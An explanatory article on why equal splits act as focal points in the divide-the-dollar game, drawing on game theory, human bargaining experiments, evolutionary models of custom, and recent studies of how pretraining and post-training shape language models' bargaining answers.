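# Equal splits as focal points between AI agents

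## The game of naming a share, and what a focal point is

An equal split gives each party the same amount of whatever they are counting. It is a standard example of a focal point in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A focal point is an outcome that players settle on without talking because each expects the others to notice it too. The idea dates from 1960 and originally concerned people. Researchers now also study focal points in AI agents, since language models increasingly have to coordinate their choices with others.

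Suppose two companies can save 100 dollars by placing a joint order with a supplier. Each company has a purchasing agent, a program that acts on its behalf, and the two agents have to divide the saving without exchanging messages. Each sends the supplier one number, the share it wants, without seeing the other's. If the two numbers add up to 100 or less, each company gets what its agent named. If they add up to more, the discount lapses and neither company gets anything.

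These are the rules of the Nash demand game, also called divide-the-dollar. The agents can also lose money by asking for too little. If they ask for 40 and 45 dollars, both get what they asked for and the supplier keeps the other 15. The part of the total that neither agent receives is the unclaimed share.

### Why the rules do not settle the answer

The usual tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) describes it as a prediction of every player's choice in which each choice is a best response to the others. If everyone believed a prediction without this property, at least one player would have a reason to deviate from it.

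Suppose one agent asks for 70 dollars and the other for 30. If the first agent asks for 71 instead, the total is 101 and it gets nothing. If it asks for 69, it loses a dollar. The other agent is in the same position at 30, so the pair is an equilibrium. So is every other pair that sums to 100, including 50 and 50, 99 and 1, and even 100 and 0, where the agent asking for 0 would still get nothing if it asked for more. There are 101 such pairs in whole dollars, and uncountably many if the agents may name any fraction of a cent.

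There is also a wasteful equilibrium, in which both agents ask for the full 100 and get nothing. Neither can do better by changing only its own demand, because the other's demand leaves nothing to claim. This is the only equilibrium in which the demands add up to more than 100. If both ask for 60, for example, either could have got 40 by asking for 40 instead.

This wasteful pair poorly describes how real players fail, though. Disagreement in experiments looks more like two players aiming at different workable splits, as Malueg (2010) discusses in *Mixed-strategy equilibria in the Nash demand game*. To capture that, he analysed equilibria in which players choose at random among several demands. He found that the two sets of demands must balance, meaning that each demand in one set has a partner in the other that brings the total to exactly the full amount.

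In *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, O'Connor (2019) illustrates this with a small version of the game, in which the resource is 10 and players can demand only 3, 5 or 7. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second asks 3 | Second asks 5 | Second asks 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First asks 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| First asks 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
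| First asks 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three cells that use up the whole 10 are the equilibria without randomness. Now let both players mix between 3 and 7, asking for 3 with probability 3/7 and for 7 with probability 4/7. A player who asks for 3 always gets 3. A player who asks for 7 gets it only when the other asks for 3, so the average is 7 × 3/7, which is also 3. Asking for 5 would get 5 × 3/7 on average, or about 2.1, so neither player wants to switch and the mixture is an equilibrium. It is a bad one, because the players clash about a third of the time and on average collect only 6 of the 10 between them. Two perfectly rational players could be stuck there, since the payoffs alone don't determine that they will end up in the middle cell, where both ask for 5.

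### What blind guessing earns

Random demands give a baseline for the 100-dollar game. If each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 100, all equally likely, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs. For a demand of *x*, 101 − *x* of the partner's possible demands keep the total at or below 100. Summing over every *x* gives 101 + 100 + … + 1 = 5,151 such pairs, or about half. Only 101 pairs, about 1%, total exactly 100.

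Multiplying each demand by the number of partner demands it fits with and adding up the results gives 171,700. Dividing that by the 10,201 possible pairs of demands gives an average payoff of 16.83 dollars per agent. Two agents that both ask for half get 50 dollars each. Blind guessers get less because about half of their pairs clash, and the pairs that fit leave about 33 dollars unclaimed on average.

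Two agents that choose their demands at random will make compatible demands about half the time, so merely avoiding a clash is not much of an achievement. The average payoff and the unclaimed share are much more informative than a count of compatible demands.

An agent that knows nothing about its partner, and treats all 101 demands as equally likely, does best by asking for 50 or 51 dollars, which earns it 25.25 dollars on average. Asking for half is therefore a sensible hedge, but it is not yet a focal point, because the agent chooses it without considering what its partner expects.

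### Schelling's answer

The equilibrium calculation doesn't explain how players settle on compatible choices. The economist Thomas Schelling addressed this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have no agreed meeting place. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, and that depends on what he predicts about her. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point for the players' expectations of one another. Reaching compatible choices this way, without messages, is called tacit coordination.

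On his account, a focal point must above all be prominent and unique, or nearly unique. The lost-and-found desk is a good meeting place unless the store has several. Prominence can come from precedent, symmetry, geometry or an accident of layout, and it depends on who is looking. People lost on a circular plain may all walk to its centre, but only people with mathematical training would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular plain.

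In a game with many equilibria, the argument becomes self-fulfilling. Myerson explains that if anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings draws attention to one equilibrium, each can expect the others to play it, which makes playing it rational. In the purchasing example, 70–30 is as stable as 50–50 once both agents expect it, but nothing in the situation indicates which agent gets 70. The equal split doesn't require deciding this, because it is the only pair in which both agents name the same number and collect the whole 100.

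In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) formalize this by giving every equilibrium *e* a score *S*(*e*) of zero or more for its salience, which is how strongly an option stands out to a player for reasons other than its payoff. A focal equilibrium is one with the highest score. Players are guaranteed to choose the same equilibrium only if they rank the equilibria and break ties in the same way. A married couple in a familiar store can more or less count on this, but for two programs it has to be checked.

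### Matching is easier than dividing

Schelling set his readers two similar puzzles, and fifty-fifty is the obvious answer to both. In one, you and a partner each divide 100 dollars into pile A and pile B, and you each receive 100 dollars if your piles match. In the other, you each write down how much you claim of the same 100 dollars, under the rules of the demand game.

The incentives differ, however. The piles are a pure coordination game, in which neither player cares where the division falls as long as both choose the same one. Aharon and colleagues give a similar case, in which two agents must name the same number between 1 and 100. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 succeed, and every success is as good as any other. With the claims, you would rather have 60–40 in your favour and your partner would rather have the reverse, although you both prefer either split to nothing. Schelling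 called games that combine shared and opposed interests in this way mixed-motive games.

He claimed that focal points work there too, because the need to agree can outweigh the disagreement over terms. Suppose two players win money only if both say "heads" or both say "tails", with heads paying 3 dollars to the first player and 2 to the second, and tails the reverse. If both choose at random, each earns 1.25 dollars on average, less than the smaller prize. If both expect heads, the second player does better by accepting it than by holding out for tails. Splitting 100 dollars in half is an even easier case, since neither side has to accept a smaller prize.

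The demand game also differs from the piles puzzle in that one kind of error loses more than the other. If a player expects the other to ask for 50, asking for 49 gives up one dollar, while asking for 51 risks losing all 50. A cautious player who is unsure what the other will do therefore has a reason to ask for less than 50. But if the other player suspects this caution, asking for a little over half becomes more attractive, and the expectation that kept both players at 50 weakens.

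Focal points can still matter when the players can talk. According to a research highlight from the American Economic Association, Schelling reasoned that negotiations can come down to a final choice at the last second, when the parties must choose without talking, as in the silent game.

### Three reasons an agent might ask for half

When an agent asks for 50, the number alone does not reveal why. The agent may value fairness, and want the two companies to end up with equal amounts. It may expect the other agent to ask for half, in which case 50 is simply the demand that pays best. Or it may be repeating a familiar answer, the one that usually follows a question about sharing. (For a program, "values" and "expects" are shorthand for what its output depends on. An agent expects half, in this sense, if its demand would change on evidence that the partner will ask for something else.)

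An agent is coordinating in Schelling's sense only if it acts on what it expects the other agent to choose. Two agents that share a habit or care about equality will agree just as reliably without considering each other's view. Schelling did not think the equal split was especially fair. He pointed out that splitting the difference over a kidnapper's ransom is equally neat numerically but not particularly just.

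The reasons can also support each other. I may expect you to ask for half because I think you are fair-minded or acting from habit. Telling the reasons apart is an old problem. O'Connor notes that economists have argued over whether a built-in dislike of unequal outcomes or a learned social norm better explains how people behave, and that a model of successful behaviour does not identify the psychology that produces it, since anything that causes the behaviour would fit the model.

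One way to test why an agent asks for 50 is to tell it that its partner has already committed to a demand of 70. An agent that was only following its expectations should now ask for 30 and collect it. An agent that cares strongly about equality might stick to 50 and accept that both sides get nothing, but so might one that is repeating a stock answer, so this test cannot distinguish fairness from habit.

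Two other games remove parts of the coordination problem. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. An equal division there cannot be an attempt to match the other player's demand, because the other player makes none. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Both get nothing if it is rejected, so a generous proposal may reflect fairness or just fear of rejection.

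The wording of the instructions can also help distinguish habit from coordination. Aharon and colleagues used a design from earlier experiments with people, asking the same question in three ways: pick an answer, guess what a partner would pick, or choose so as to coordinate with the partner. An answer that is common under "pick" may be only a habit. If it becomes more common under "coordinate", the prospect of a partner is affecting the choice. Schelling found this kind of shift in people, who gave various favourites when asked for any positive number but tended to choose 1 when they had to match.

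### Where language models come in

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. They first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained in how to behave. If stories, textbooks and advice columns often resolve the sharing of a sum with "half each", this first stage alone can make that a likely continuation. Developers then apply post-training, which shapes the base model's behaviour through human feedback on its answers or through reinforcement learning, where training rewards outputs that score well on some task. A company's purchasing agent would normally run on a model that has been through both stages, and post-training could strengthen or weaken a habit of equal division.

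The outcome also depends on the partner. In self-play, a model plays against a copy of itself. The copies share all their training, so they tend to give similar answers, which is enough in a pure matching game. In the demand game, the shared answer must also be 50. Two copies that both ask for 60 get nothing, and two that both ask for 40 leave 20 dollars unclaimed. In cross-play, a model faces a different model, possibly from another developer, and a habit that worked with its copy may not work with the other model.

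Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested 23 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in 276 pairs. Of these, 23 paired a model with itself and 253 paired two different models. Each pair played divide-the-dollar for five rounds, and after each round both players saw the other's demand and the reasoning behind it. Only the first round is strictly tacit, because from the second round on a model can reach 50 by reading what its partner just did.

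## Why people settle on half

Most people who play the demand game without communicating ask for half. One explanation is symmetry. When nothing distinguishes the players, only an equal split treats them alike and uses up the whole sum, so they can find it by reasoning. The other explanation is that people ask for half out of custom, because they have seen others divide things that way and expect to see it again.

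Both explanations predict the same split when two strangers divide 100 dollars. They predict different splits when the players differ in a way both can see, or when the players come from places with different habits.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose two players divide $100, and the first gets *x* dollars while the second gets the rest. If they swap places, the first gets 100 − *x*, so a 70–30 split becomes 30–70. The split stays the same only if *x* = 100 − *x*, which means *x* is 50.

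If both players read the same instructions and neither can find a difference between their positions, any reasoning that leads one to ask for 70 should lead the other to ask for 70 too, and the two demands are incompatible. Since the same reasoning leads them to the same demand, the best one for both to make is 50.

Choosing at random doesn't improve on this. If both players draw their demands from the same lottery, their average payoffs must be equal. The two payoffs can never total more than 100, so neither player can average more than 50. If both ask for 50 instead, each gets 50 every time.

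In 1950, the mathematician John Nash made symmetry one of the conditions of his theory of bargaining. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, describe it as a fairness condition: players with the same possibilities should get equal outcomes. Nash also required efficiency, meaning that no available outcome could make one player better off without making the other worse off. Together, his conditions select the division with the largest product of the two players' gains. For 100 dollars between people who value money alike, 50 × 50 gives 2,500, while 60 × 40 gives 2,400 and 70 × 30 gives 2,100.

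These conditions describe a reasonable agreement, and real players may not meet them. The symmetry argument also fails once the players have named roles. A buyer and a seller who both know the rule "buyers ask for 60, sellers for 40" could follow it and collect the whole sum between them.

### What people did when asked

Schelling put his questions to an unscientific sample of a few dozen people, who had no money at stake and could not talk to each other. Asked to divide 100 dollars into two piles the same way a partner would, 36 of 41 people made the piles equal. In the demand game, where each person claimed a share, 36 of 40 claimed 50 dollars. Of the other four, one claimed 49 dollars and another claimed 49.99.

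If you paired those 40 people at random, both would have asked for exactly 50 in about 81% of pairs, and the demands would have been compatible in at least 90%. Two people guessing at random would both pick 50 about once in 10,000 tries. But Schelling's respondents had no real money at stake, and a real chance of getting 60 dollars might have tempted some of them to ask for more.

Nydegger and Owen used real money and let people talk. They recruited 60 male undergraduates, seated them in pairs across a table and gave each a dollar to keep. They then put another dollar between the two, which the pair could keep if they agreed how to divide it. All ten pairs in this condition split it equally.

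In a second condition, one player could receive no more than 60 cents, while the other could receive the whole dollar. A rival to Nash's theory, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, divides the gains in proportion to the most each player could hope for. With hopes of 60 cents and a dollar, it predicts 37.5 cents for the capped player and 62.5 for the other. Again all ten pairs split the dollar equally. (So did the ten pairs in a third condition, who divided chips worth twice as much to one player as to the other, and ended with equal money.)

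In the second condition, the players were no longer interchangeable. The uncapped player had an obvious argument for a larger share, but either nobody made it or nobody accepted it. Nydegger and Owen attribute this to a widespread norm of fairness, which people fall back on when they have few other cues about how to behave.

The agreement among all thirty pairs is striking, but the setting favoured it. Arguing with a stranger across a table over ten cents is awkward. The players could also talk, so they didn't need a focal point to coordinate. The experiment shows that people readily agree to equal division, but it can't show whether they would have chosen it without talking.

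### Taking the symmetry away

A better test keeps the players silent and makes their positions visibly different. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a card game that Judith Mehta and two colleagues ran in 1992. Each player received four cards from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth 10 pounds, and no other combination was worth anything. The players had to pool their cards to get the money, which they then divided under the rules of the demand game.

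When both players held two aces, 95% of them asked for 5 pounds. When one held a single ace and the other held three, they could also have divided the money by aces, at 2.50 pounds per ace. 33% of those with one ace asked for 2.50 pounds, but only 12% of those with three asked for 7.50. The most common demand was still 5 pounds, made by 48% of the players with one ace and 52% of those with three.

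If two players with unequal cards were paired at random, both would have asked for 5 pounds about a quarter of the time, and both would have asked for shares matching their aces about 4% of the time. Among players with three aces, 24% asked for 6 pounds, a compromise that failed whenever their partner asked for half.

Symmetry explains only part of the appeal of half. When the cards differed, the proportion asking for half fell by more than 40 percentage points, but half was still the most common request. Custom could explain the rest, or a belief that the aces were luck and deserved no reward.

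In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), players first earned the amounts they would receive if bargaining failed. About a quarter of the time, one player's amount was more than half the total, so an equal split would have left that player worse off than no deal. People still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts.

### When half doesn't say who gets what

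When two people divide 100 dollars, "half" is enough to settle what each should claim, because any 50 dollars are as good as any other 50. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game in which players must also choose which objects to claim. Without communicating, two players see a grid on a screen, with one player's base on the left, the other's on the right, and valuable discs on the squares between them. Each player privately records which discs to claim. If no disc is claimed by both, the players keep what they claimed, but if any claims overlap, both get nothing.

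In some games, each player had one disc closer to their own base. In others, both discs lay in the middle column, equally far from both bases. Distance did not affect a disc's value, so it served only as a hint. The table shows the results Isoni, Sugden and Zheng report for games with two discs. Each percentage is the share of the money on the grid that players would collect on average.

| Disc values, in pounds | One disc nearer each player | Both discs in the middle |
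|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

When two 5-pound discs lay in the middle, an equal split was obvious. Players still collected less than half the money, slightly less than if each had tossed a coin to pick a disc. They presumably knew they should take one disc each, but had no way to decide who took which. Putting one disc nearer each player solved most of that problem.

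The top two rows on the left have the same hint, but one disc is worth a pound more in the 6–5 game. Adding that pound lowered average collections from 8.44 pounds out of 10 to 7.13 out of 11. Clashes were frequent in the 6–5 game even though 76% of players on the left and 78% on the right claimed the nearer disc.

An even smaller difference in payoffs similarly reduced coordination in an experiment by Vincent Crawford and colleagues, which Isoni, Sugden and Zheng also review. Two players each chose between options labelled X and Y, trying to match. When both options paid everyone 5 dollars, 76% chose X, so random pairs would match 64% of the time. When each option paid a different player an extra 10 cents, the matching rate fell to 38%.

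These results suggest that equal division has a practical advantage. In a 60–40 split, the player who gets less would prefer the reverse and can hold out for it. Reversing an equal split changes nothing, so neither player can hold out in this way.

Isoni, Sugden and Zheng tested whether players fail to agree because payoffs are unequal or because they disagree about who should get more. In their "pizza night" game, both workable outcomes favour the same player, so payoffs are unequal but there is no conflict over who gets more. Even with payoffs of 17 and 4, players agreed more often than when each preferred a different outcome, though less often than with equal payoffs. Disagreement about who should get more caused most of the drop in agreement.

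But a visible cue can also lead players who don't communicate to an unequal split, if the player who gets less doesn't give up too much. In the games with unequal discs, nearness raised the amount collected and consistently gave one side more. The effect was significant for the 6–5 and 8–3 games but not for 10–1.

Communication makes equality more important. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues later gave players 90 seconds to make and revise claims while watching each other's (*Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, 2014). The players rarely left a disc unclaimed, and among divisions that used every disc, they tended to choose the least unequal. Nearness mainly affected who got the larger part when an equal split was impossible.

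### How the players might be reasoning

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested two accounts of what players are thinking. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a naive player picks whatever comes to mind. A slightly more thoughtful player guesses what that would be and chooses the best reply, a still more thoughtful one replies to that player, and so on. In team reasoning, each player asks which rule would serve both of them best if both followed it, and then follows that rule.

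In the demand game, the hierarchy leads to half only if the naive player asks for half. If the naive player asks for 50, the best reply is 50, so every player above asks for 50 too. But if the naive player asks for 60, the next player up asks for 40, the one above that asks for 60, and the demands keep alternating.

Random naive demands don't quite lead to half either. The best reply to them is 50 or 51, as calculated earlier for an unknown partner. A player who expects those two numbers with equal probability should ask for 49, which is safe against both. So the theory explains how an existing tendency to choose half could spread through a chain of guesses, but not where that tendency comes from, for which custom is an obvious candidate.

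In team reasoning, players reach half through the symmetry argument. Two players with identical roles need one rule for both, and "ask for 50" is the best available. This explanation doesn't require a naive player who already favours half. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schelling considered the chain-of-guesses explanation and rejected it in favour of something closer to team reasoning.

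A simple matching game can distinguish the two accounts. You and a partner each choose one of three options and get paid only if you match. Two of the options pay each of you 10, the third pays each of you 9, and nothing else sets them apart. A player who expects a naive partner to go for a 10 also picks one of the 10s, matches only half the time, and earns 5 on average. Team reasoners notice that they can't tell the 10s apart, so they both choose the 9 and get it every time.

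Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments on people, one of which strongly supported team reasoning while the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. They also used questionnaires and concluded that people's reasoning depends on the context. This is plausible, but it leaves open which kind of reasoning people use in bargaining. Researchers have since put questions from this work to language models.

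In a 2025 experiment with 100 participants, Isoni and colleagues changed one rule of the disc game. If both players claimed the same disc, they lost only that disc and kept any others they had claimed alone. Under this rule, claiming every disc never loses a player money, because the player still collects whatever the partner leaves. A player choosing the best reply to any guess about the partner should therefore claim every disc, but if both players do so, they collect nothing.

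When the grid held two discs worth 5 pounds each, 49 people claimed both and 51 claimed just one. Over 24 different games, 41 people claimed everything more than half the time. Another 45 usually claimed an equal share, or one of the two shares in the most nearly equal division available. People seem to approach the problem differently, and many don't stick to one approach.

Asking for half in this game doesn't prove team reasoning, however. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes might also claim one 5-pound disc, to avoid leaving the partner with nothing. The unequal games are harder to explain that way. Of the players whom the layout put at a disadvantage and who claimed one of the two least unequal shares, 68% claimed the smaller one. A player who hated falling behind could have denied the partner the larger disc by claiming it too, at no cost.

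### How a custom of asking for half can survive

Custom can work without this kind of reasoning. In O'Connor's small demand game, people ask for 3, 5 or 7 out of 10. Suppose a large population plays it in random pairs, with no roles, and people gradually switch to whichever demand has been earning more.

If pairs of people divide 10 and everyone asks for 5, everyone earns 5. A newcomer who asks for 7 earns nothing, because the two requests always add up to more than 10, and one who asks for 3 earns 3. No one copies either newcomer, so the custom is stable.

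The mixed equilibrium from the previous section can also describe a population in which three-sevenths of the people are modest and ask for 3, and four-sevenths are greedy and ask for 7. Both kinds earn 3 on average. If the greedy become more common, they meet each other more often and earn less, so some switch to asking for 3. If they become rarer, asking for 7 earns more than asking for 3, so some modest people switch to asking for 7.

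Asking for 5 earns less than 3 when few people do it, so a few people who want equal division do worse than everyone around them. If a fraction *q* of the population asks for 5 and the rest stay modest and greedy in the same proportions, the average payoff to asking for 5 is (15 + 20*q*)/7. This exceeds 3 once *q* is above 0.3, so equal division can take over only if enough people already ask for 5.

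Both populations play the same game, and neither gives anyone a special role. One earns 5 per person and the other earns 3 only because their histories differ. A symmetric game therefore doesn't guarantee an equal split when people copy what has worked instead of reasoning about the rules.

### Why half tends to last

The economist H. Peyton Young (1993), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining*, worked out which custom a society of two groups, such as landlords and tenants, will have in the long run if people occasionally make mistakes. In each period, a member of one group plays the demand game with a member of the other. Each player looks up a random sample of the other group's recent demands, uses it to forecast the other player's demand, and chooses the best reply. Once in a while, a player makes a mistake and demands an arbitrary amount instead.

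Any division that uses up the whole sum can become a custom, even a very unequal one. But enough arbitrary demands can accumulate by chance to make the other side change what it asks for. When such demands are rare, the society spends almost all its time at the custom that takes the most arbitrary demands to overturn.

Counting the errors in the 3-5-7 game shows why this favours half. Suppose both groups ask for 5, and a tenant finds that a fraction *p* of landlords have recently asked for 7. If she keeps asking for 5, she averages 5(1 − *p*). If she asks for 3, she always gets it, so she switches to 3 when *p* is more than 2/5. The custom can also end if landlords raise their demands to 7, but they do this only when more than 5/7 of the tenants in their sample have asked for 3.

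Now suppose landlords customarily ask for 7 and tenants for 3. A landlord finds that a fraction *p* of tenants have asked for 5. Asking for 7 yields 7(1 − *p*) on average, while asking for 5 always succeeds, so the landlord switches to 5 when *p* is more than 2/7, or about 29%. The unequal custom is easier to overturn because the landlord's demand for 7 succeeds only when the tenant asks for no more than 3.

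With samples of 35 past demands, it takes 15 errors to end the equal custom and 11 to end the unequal one. If one demand in a hundred is an error, a run of 15 errors is 100 million times less likely than a run of 11.

In Young's result, the lasting custom is half, or as close to it as the units allow, if everyone has the same attitude to risk and both sides look at equally large samples. A side that is better informed tends to get more, and a side that is more afraid of ending up with nothing tends to get less. Even with these differences, half is the lasting custom if people sometimes change sides, as when a landlord later becomes a tenant.

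Symmetry is part of the explanation here too. The similarity of the two groups makes half the hardest custom to dislodge, even though nobody in the model reasons about fairness or about swapping places. O'Connor calls the tendency of fair demands to evolve one of the central findings of such models, though she also points to dissenting work. The result concerns the very long run, and a society could keep an unequal custom for generations before enough errors happened to coincide.

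### Customs outside the laboratory

Young and Burke later looked for this sort of pattern in crop-share contracts, using a 1995 survey of Illinois farms (*Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, 2001). Under these contracts, a tenant farmer pays the landowner with part of the harvest. Land quality varies between farms, so you might expect the shares to vary too, with an owner of excellent soil getting perhaps 53% and an owner of poor soil 38%.

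Almost all the contracts used one of three simple divisions instead. In the north of the state, owner and tenant usually took half each. In the south, where the soil is generally poorer, the tenant usually took three-fifths or two-thirds. Within each region, farms with quite different soil had the same terms. If one field yields 100 bushels an acre and another 140, a half share gives the tenant 50 bushels an acre on the first and 70 on the second for much the same work.

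The difference between regions makes some economic sense, since tenants on poor land need a larger share of a smaller crop. The uniformity within each region looks like custom, though this isn't conclusive because the parties can also adjust other terms, such as who pays for seed and fertiliser. Still, the southern contracts suggest that half isn't the only natural way to divide a harvest.

Researchers can use the ultimatum game to compare more distant cultures. According to Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, the average offer in most experiments is between 40% and 50% of the money, and an equal split is often the most common offer. Responders often reject offers below 20%. For a long time, most participants in these experiments were students.

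Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The most common Machiguenga offer was only 15%, and responders almost always accepted. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people turned down offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues connected this to a local tradition in which accepting a large gift creates a debt.

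Offers were generally higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on working with others outside the family. Individual traits such as age and sex explained little. This is strong evidence that people learn the usual offer from those around them.

This evidence is less informative about the silent demand game. Proposers and responders have different powers, as do owners and tenants, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply to either pair. A low offer may also mean only that the proposer doesn't fear rejection. The field studies show how custom guides the split when roles differ, but they don't show that two Machiguenga players with identical roles would fail to ask for half.

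Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing came closer to testing that in 2014, in another experiment that Isoni, Sugden and Zheng review. People in the United States and India tried to choose the same one of three colours. One colour favoured the first player, another favoured the second, and the third gave both the same amount. When nothing drew attention to a particular colour, people most often chose the equal option. When the experimenters made one of the unequal options stand out, Indian participants were more likely than Americans to choose it. Americans responded more strongly when the equal option stood out.

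### What is structural and what is learned

An equal split is the only division that treats interchangeable players alike and leaves nothing unclaimed. Swapping the players' shares also leaves it unchanged, so they don't have to argue about who gets the larger one. Both properties follow from the structure of the game, so anyone who understands the rules can work them out, and they would hold even in a society that had never divided anything equally.

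People have to learn whether others will settle on half, and which differences between players justify a different split. The evidence that custom matters is strongest on the second point. An Illinois tenant farmer may be entitled to two-thirds of the crop because of the county the farm is in, while a card player with three of the four aces will often settle for half.

People can also pick up the equal split from custom, without ever considering the reason for it. In Young's model, players look only at what others have asked for in the past, yet they still settle on half most of the time. They could learn a 70–30 split the same way if their records came from a society that divided things like that.

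## How the habit of equal division gets into a language model

The players in Young's model learn from a sample of past demands, while a language model learns from far more examples, because its training text describes many people sharing things.

Researchers have measured how post-training changes a model's predictions about human bargainers and how reinforcement learning affects agents that divide goods. The link between equal splits in the training text and those in a model's answers is still an inference, though a fairly safe one.

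### From text to a likely answer

A base model predicts text by giving a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next.

Suppose the training text has a thousand passages in which two friends agree to divide some money fairly, and in 800 of them each friend then gets half. A model that can't tell these passages apart gets its best score by giving "half" a probability of 80%.

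The prediction depends on the rest of the passage. In a story about haggling, a seller's first price is usually well above what the seller will accept. The same base model could therefore predict an equal split in a story about friends and a much larger demand in a story about traders.

Training text also includes decades of game theorists' writing about how to divide a dollar, so a model may recall the published answer. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested models on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. To guard against recall, they left out the game's name and relabelled the two actions A and B.

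To measure the effect of the training text directly, researchers would have to count the equal and unequal splits in a corpus, change their proportions and train a new model on the result, which would be expensive for a large model. The studies below start from already trained models, so they can't isolate what the text contributed.

### What post-training does to the odds

In training from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request, and developers use these comparisons to build a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly, while penalizing it for departing too far from its original behavior.

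Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of this process:

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty for change. A small β lets the rewards change the model a lot.

Suppose a base model playing the 100-dollar game asks for 50 dollars 40% of the time, 60 dollars 30% of the time, and other amounts the rest of the time. The reward for asking for 50 is one point higher than for any other demand, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of 50 by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 40% to 83%.

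After post-training, the chance that two copies choosing independently both ask for 50 is 69%, up from 16%. The training makes the copies more predictable, which helps when they need to match.

The same process can also weaken the habit. If the reward favours 60 by one point instead, the probability of 60 rises from 30% to 76%, and the probability of 50 falls to about 14%. Two copies of the model will then usually ask for more than there is to divide. If every demand earns the same reward, the process leaves the base model's habit unchanged.

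The effect of post-training depends on what people reward. Shapira and colleagues say that raters approve of answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, which would favour an equal split. But they are describing human feedback in general, not how raters judge demands in a bargaining game. Someone rating a purchasing agent might prefer one that drives a harder bargain for its company.

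### Which models predict people better

Shapira and colleagues tested the effects of post-training by comparing 120 pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. They checked which model in each pair better predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games.

In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. The money lost value with each round, and if the players never agreed, both got nothing. One player was a person. The other was a language model using an ordinary name such as Alice, and the person was not told that it was a model. Shapira and colleagues used 1,788 decisions by people to accept or reject an offer.

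The models under test predicted people's decisions rather than playing themselves. Each one read the rules and the conversation up to the person's decision, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to "accept" and "reject" as the next word. If a model gave 60% to "accept" and 20% to "reject", they counted this as a predicted 75% chance of acceptance. They measured how closely these predictions correlated with what people did.

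They repeated this with three other kinds of game. In the persuasion game, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller's message about a product. In the negotiation game, two players haggled over the price of one item. The repeated matrix games were ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

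The table shows how many pairs each side won. Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which either model put too little probability on the allowed answers, or in which both models predicted people poorly.

| Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
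| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Over whole games, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. Their advantage in bargaining was larger among bigger models. Prompt format doesn't explain the result, because base models still won about five times as often when both models received the same format, whether plain text or a chat layout. Telling the models to play a fair or selfish role also made little difference.

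The result reversed when the players had no history. Post-trained models were better at predicting people's first decisions in bargaining, and clearly better at predicting their decisions in games played only once. They were also better at predicting choices between lotteries, which involve no other player.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards how people are supposed to behave. People stay closer to the textbook answer in a single decision, whereas after a few rounds they retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, which raters tend not to reward in a model. The reversal is also evidence against post-training simply damaging a model's knowledge of people, because a damaged model should have done worse everywhere.

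The one-shot results are the most relevant to the silent demand game. They fit the idea that post-training makes a model's answers more conventional, and half is the conventional answer. But the researchers measured predictions, and a model can correctly predict that someone will accept 40 dollars and still ask for half itself. They also studied decisions to accept or reject rather than choices of an amount, so the results don't show whether base or post-trained models would name 50 more often.

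Shapira and colleagues also found that post-trained models' predictions on one-shot games were closer to Nash equilibrium than base models' predictions, with an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28. This doesn't show that post-trained models are better at finding a focal point, because when a game had several equilibria without randomness, the researchers compared the predictions with the mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random.

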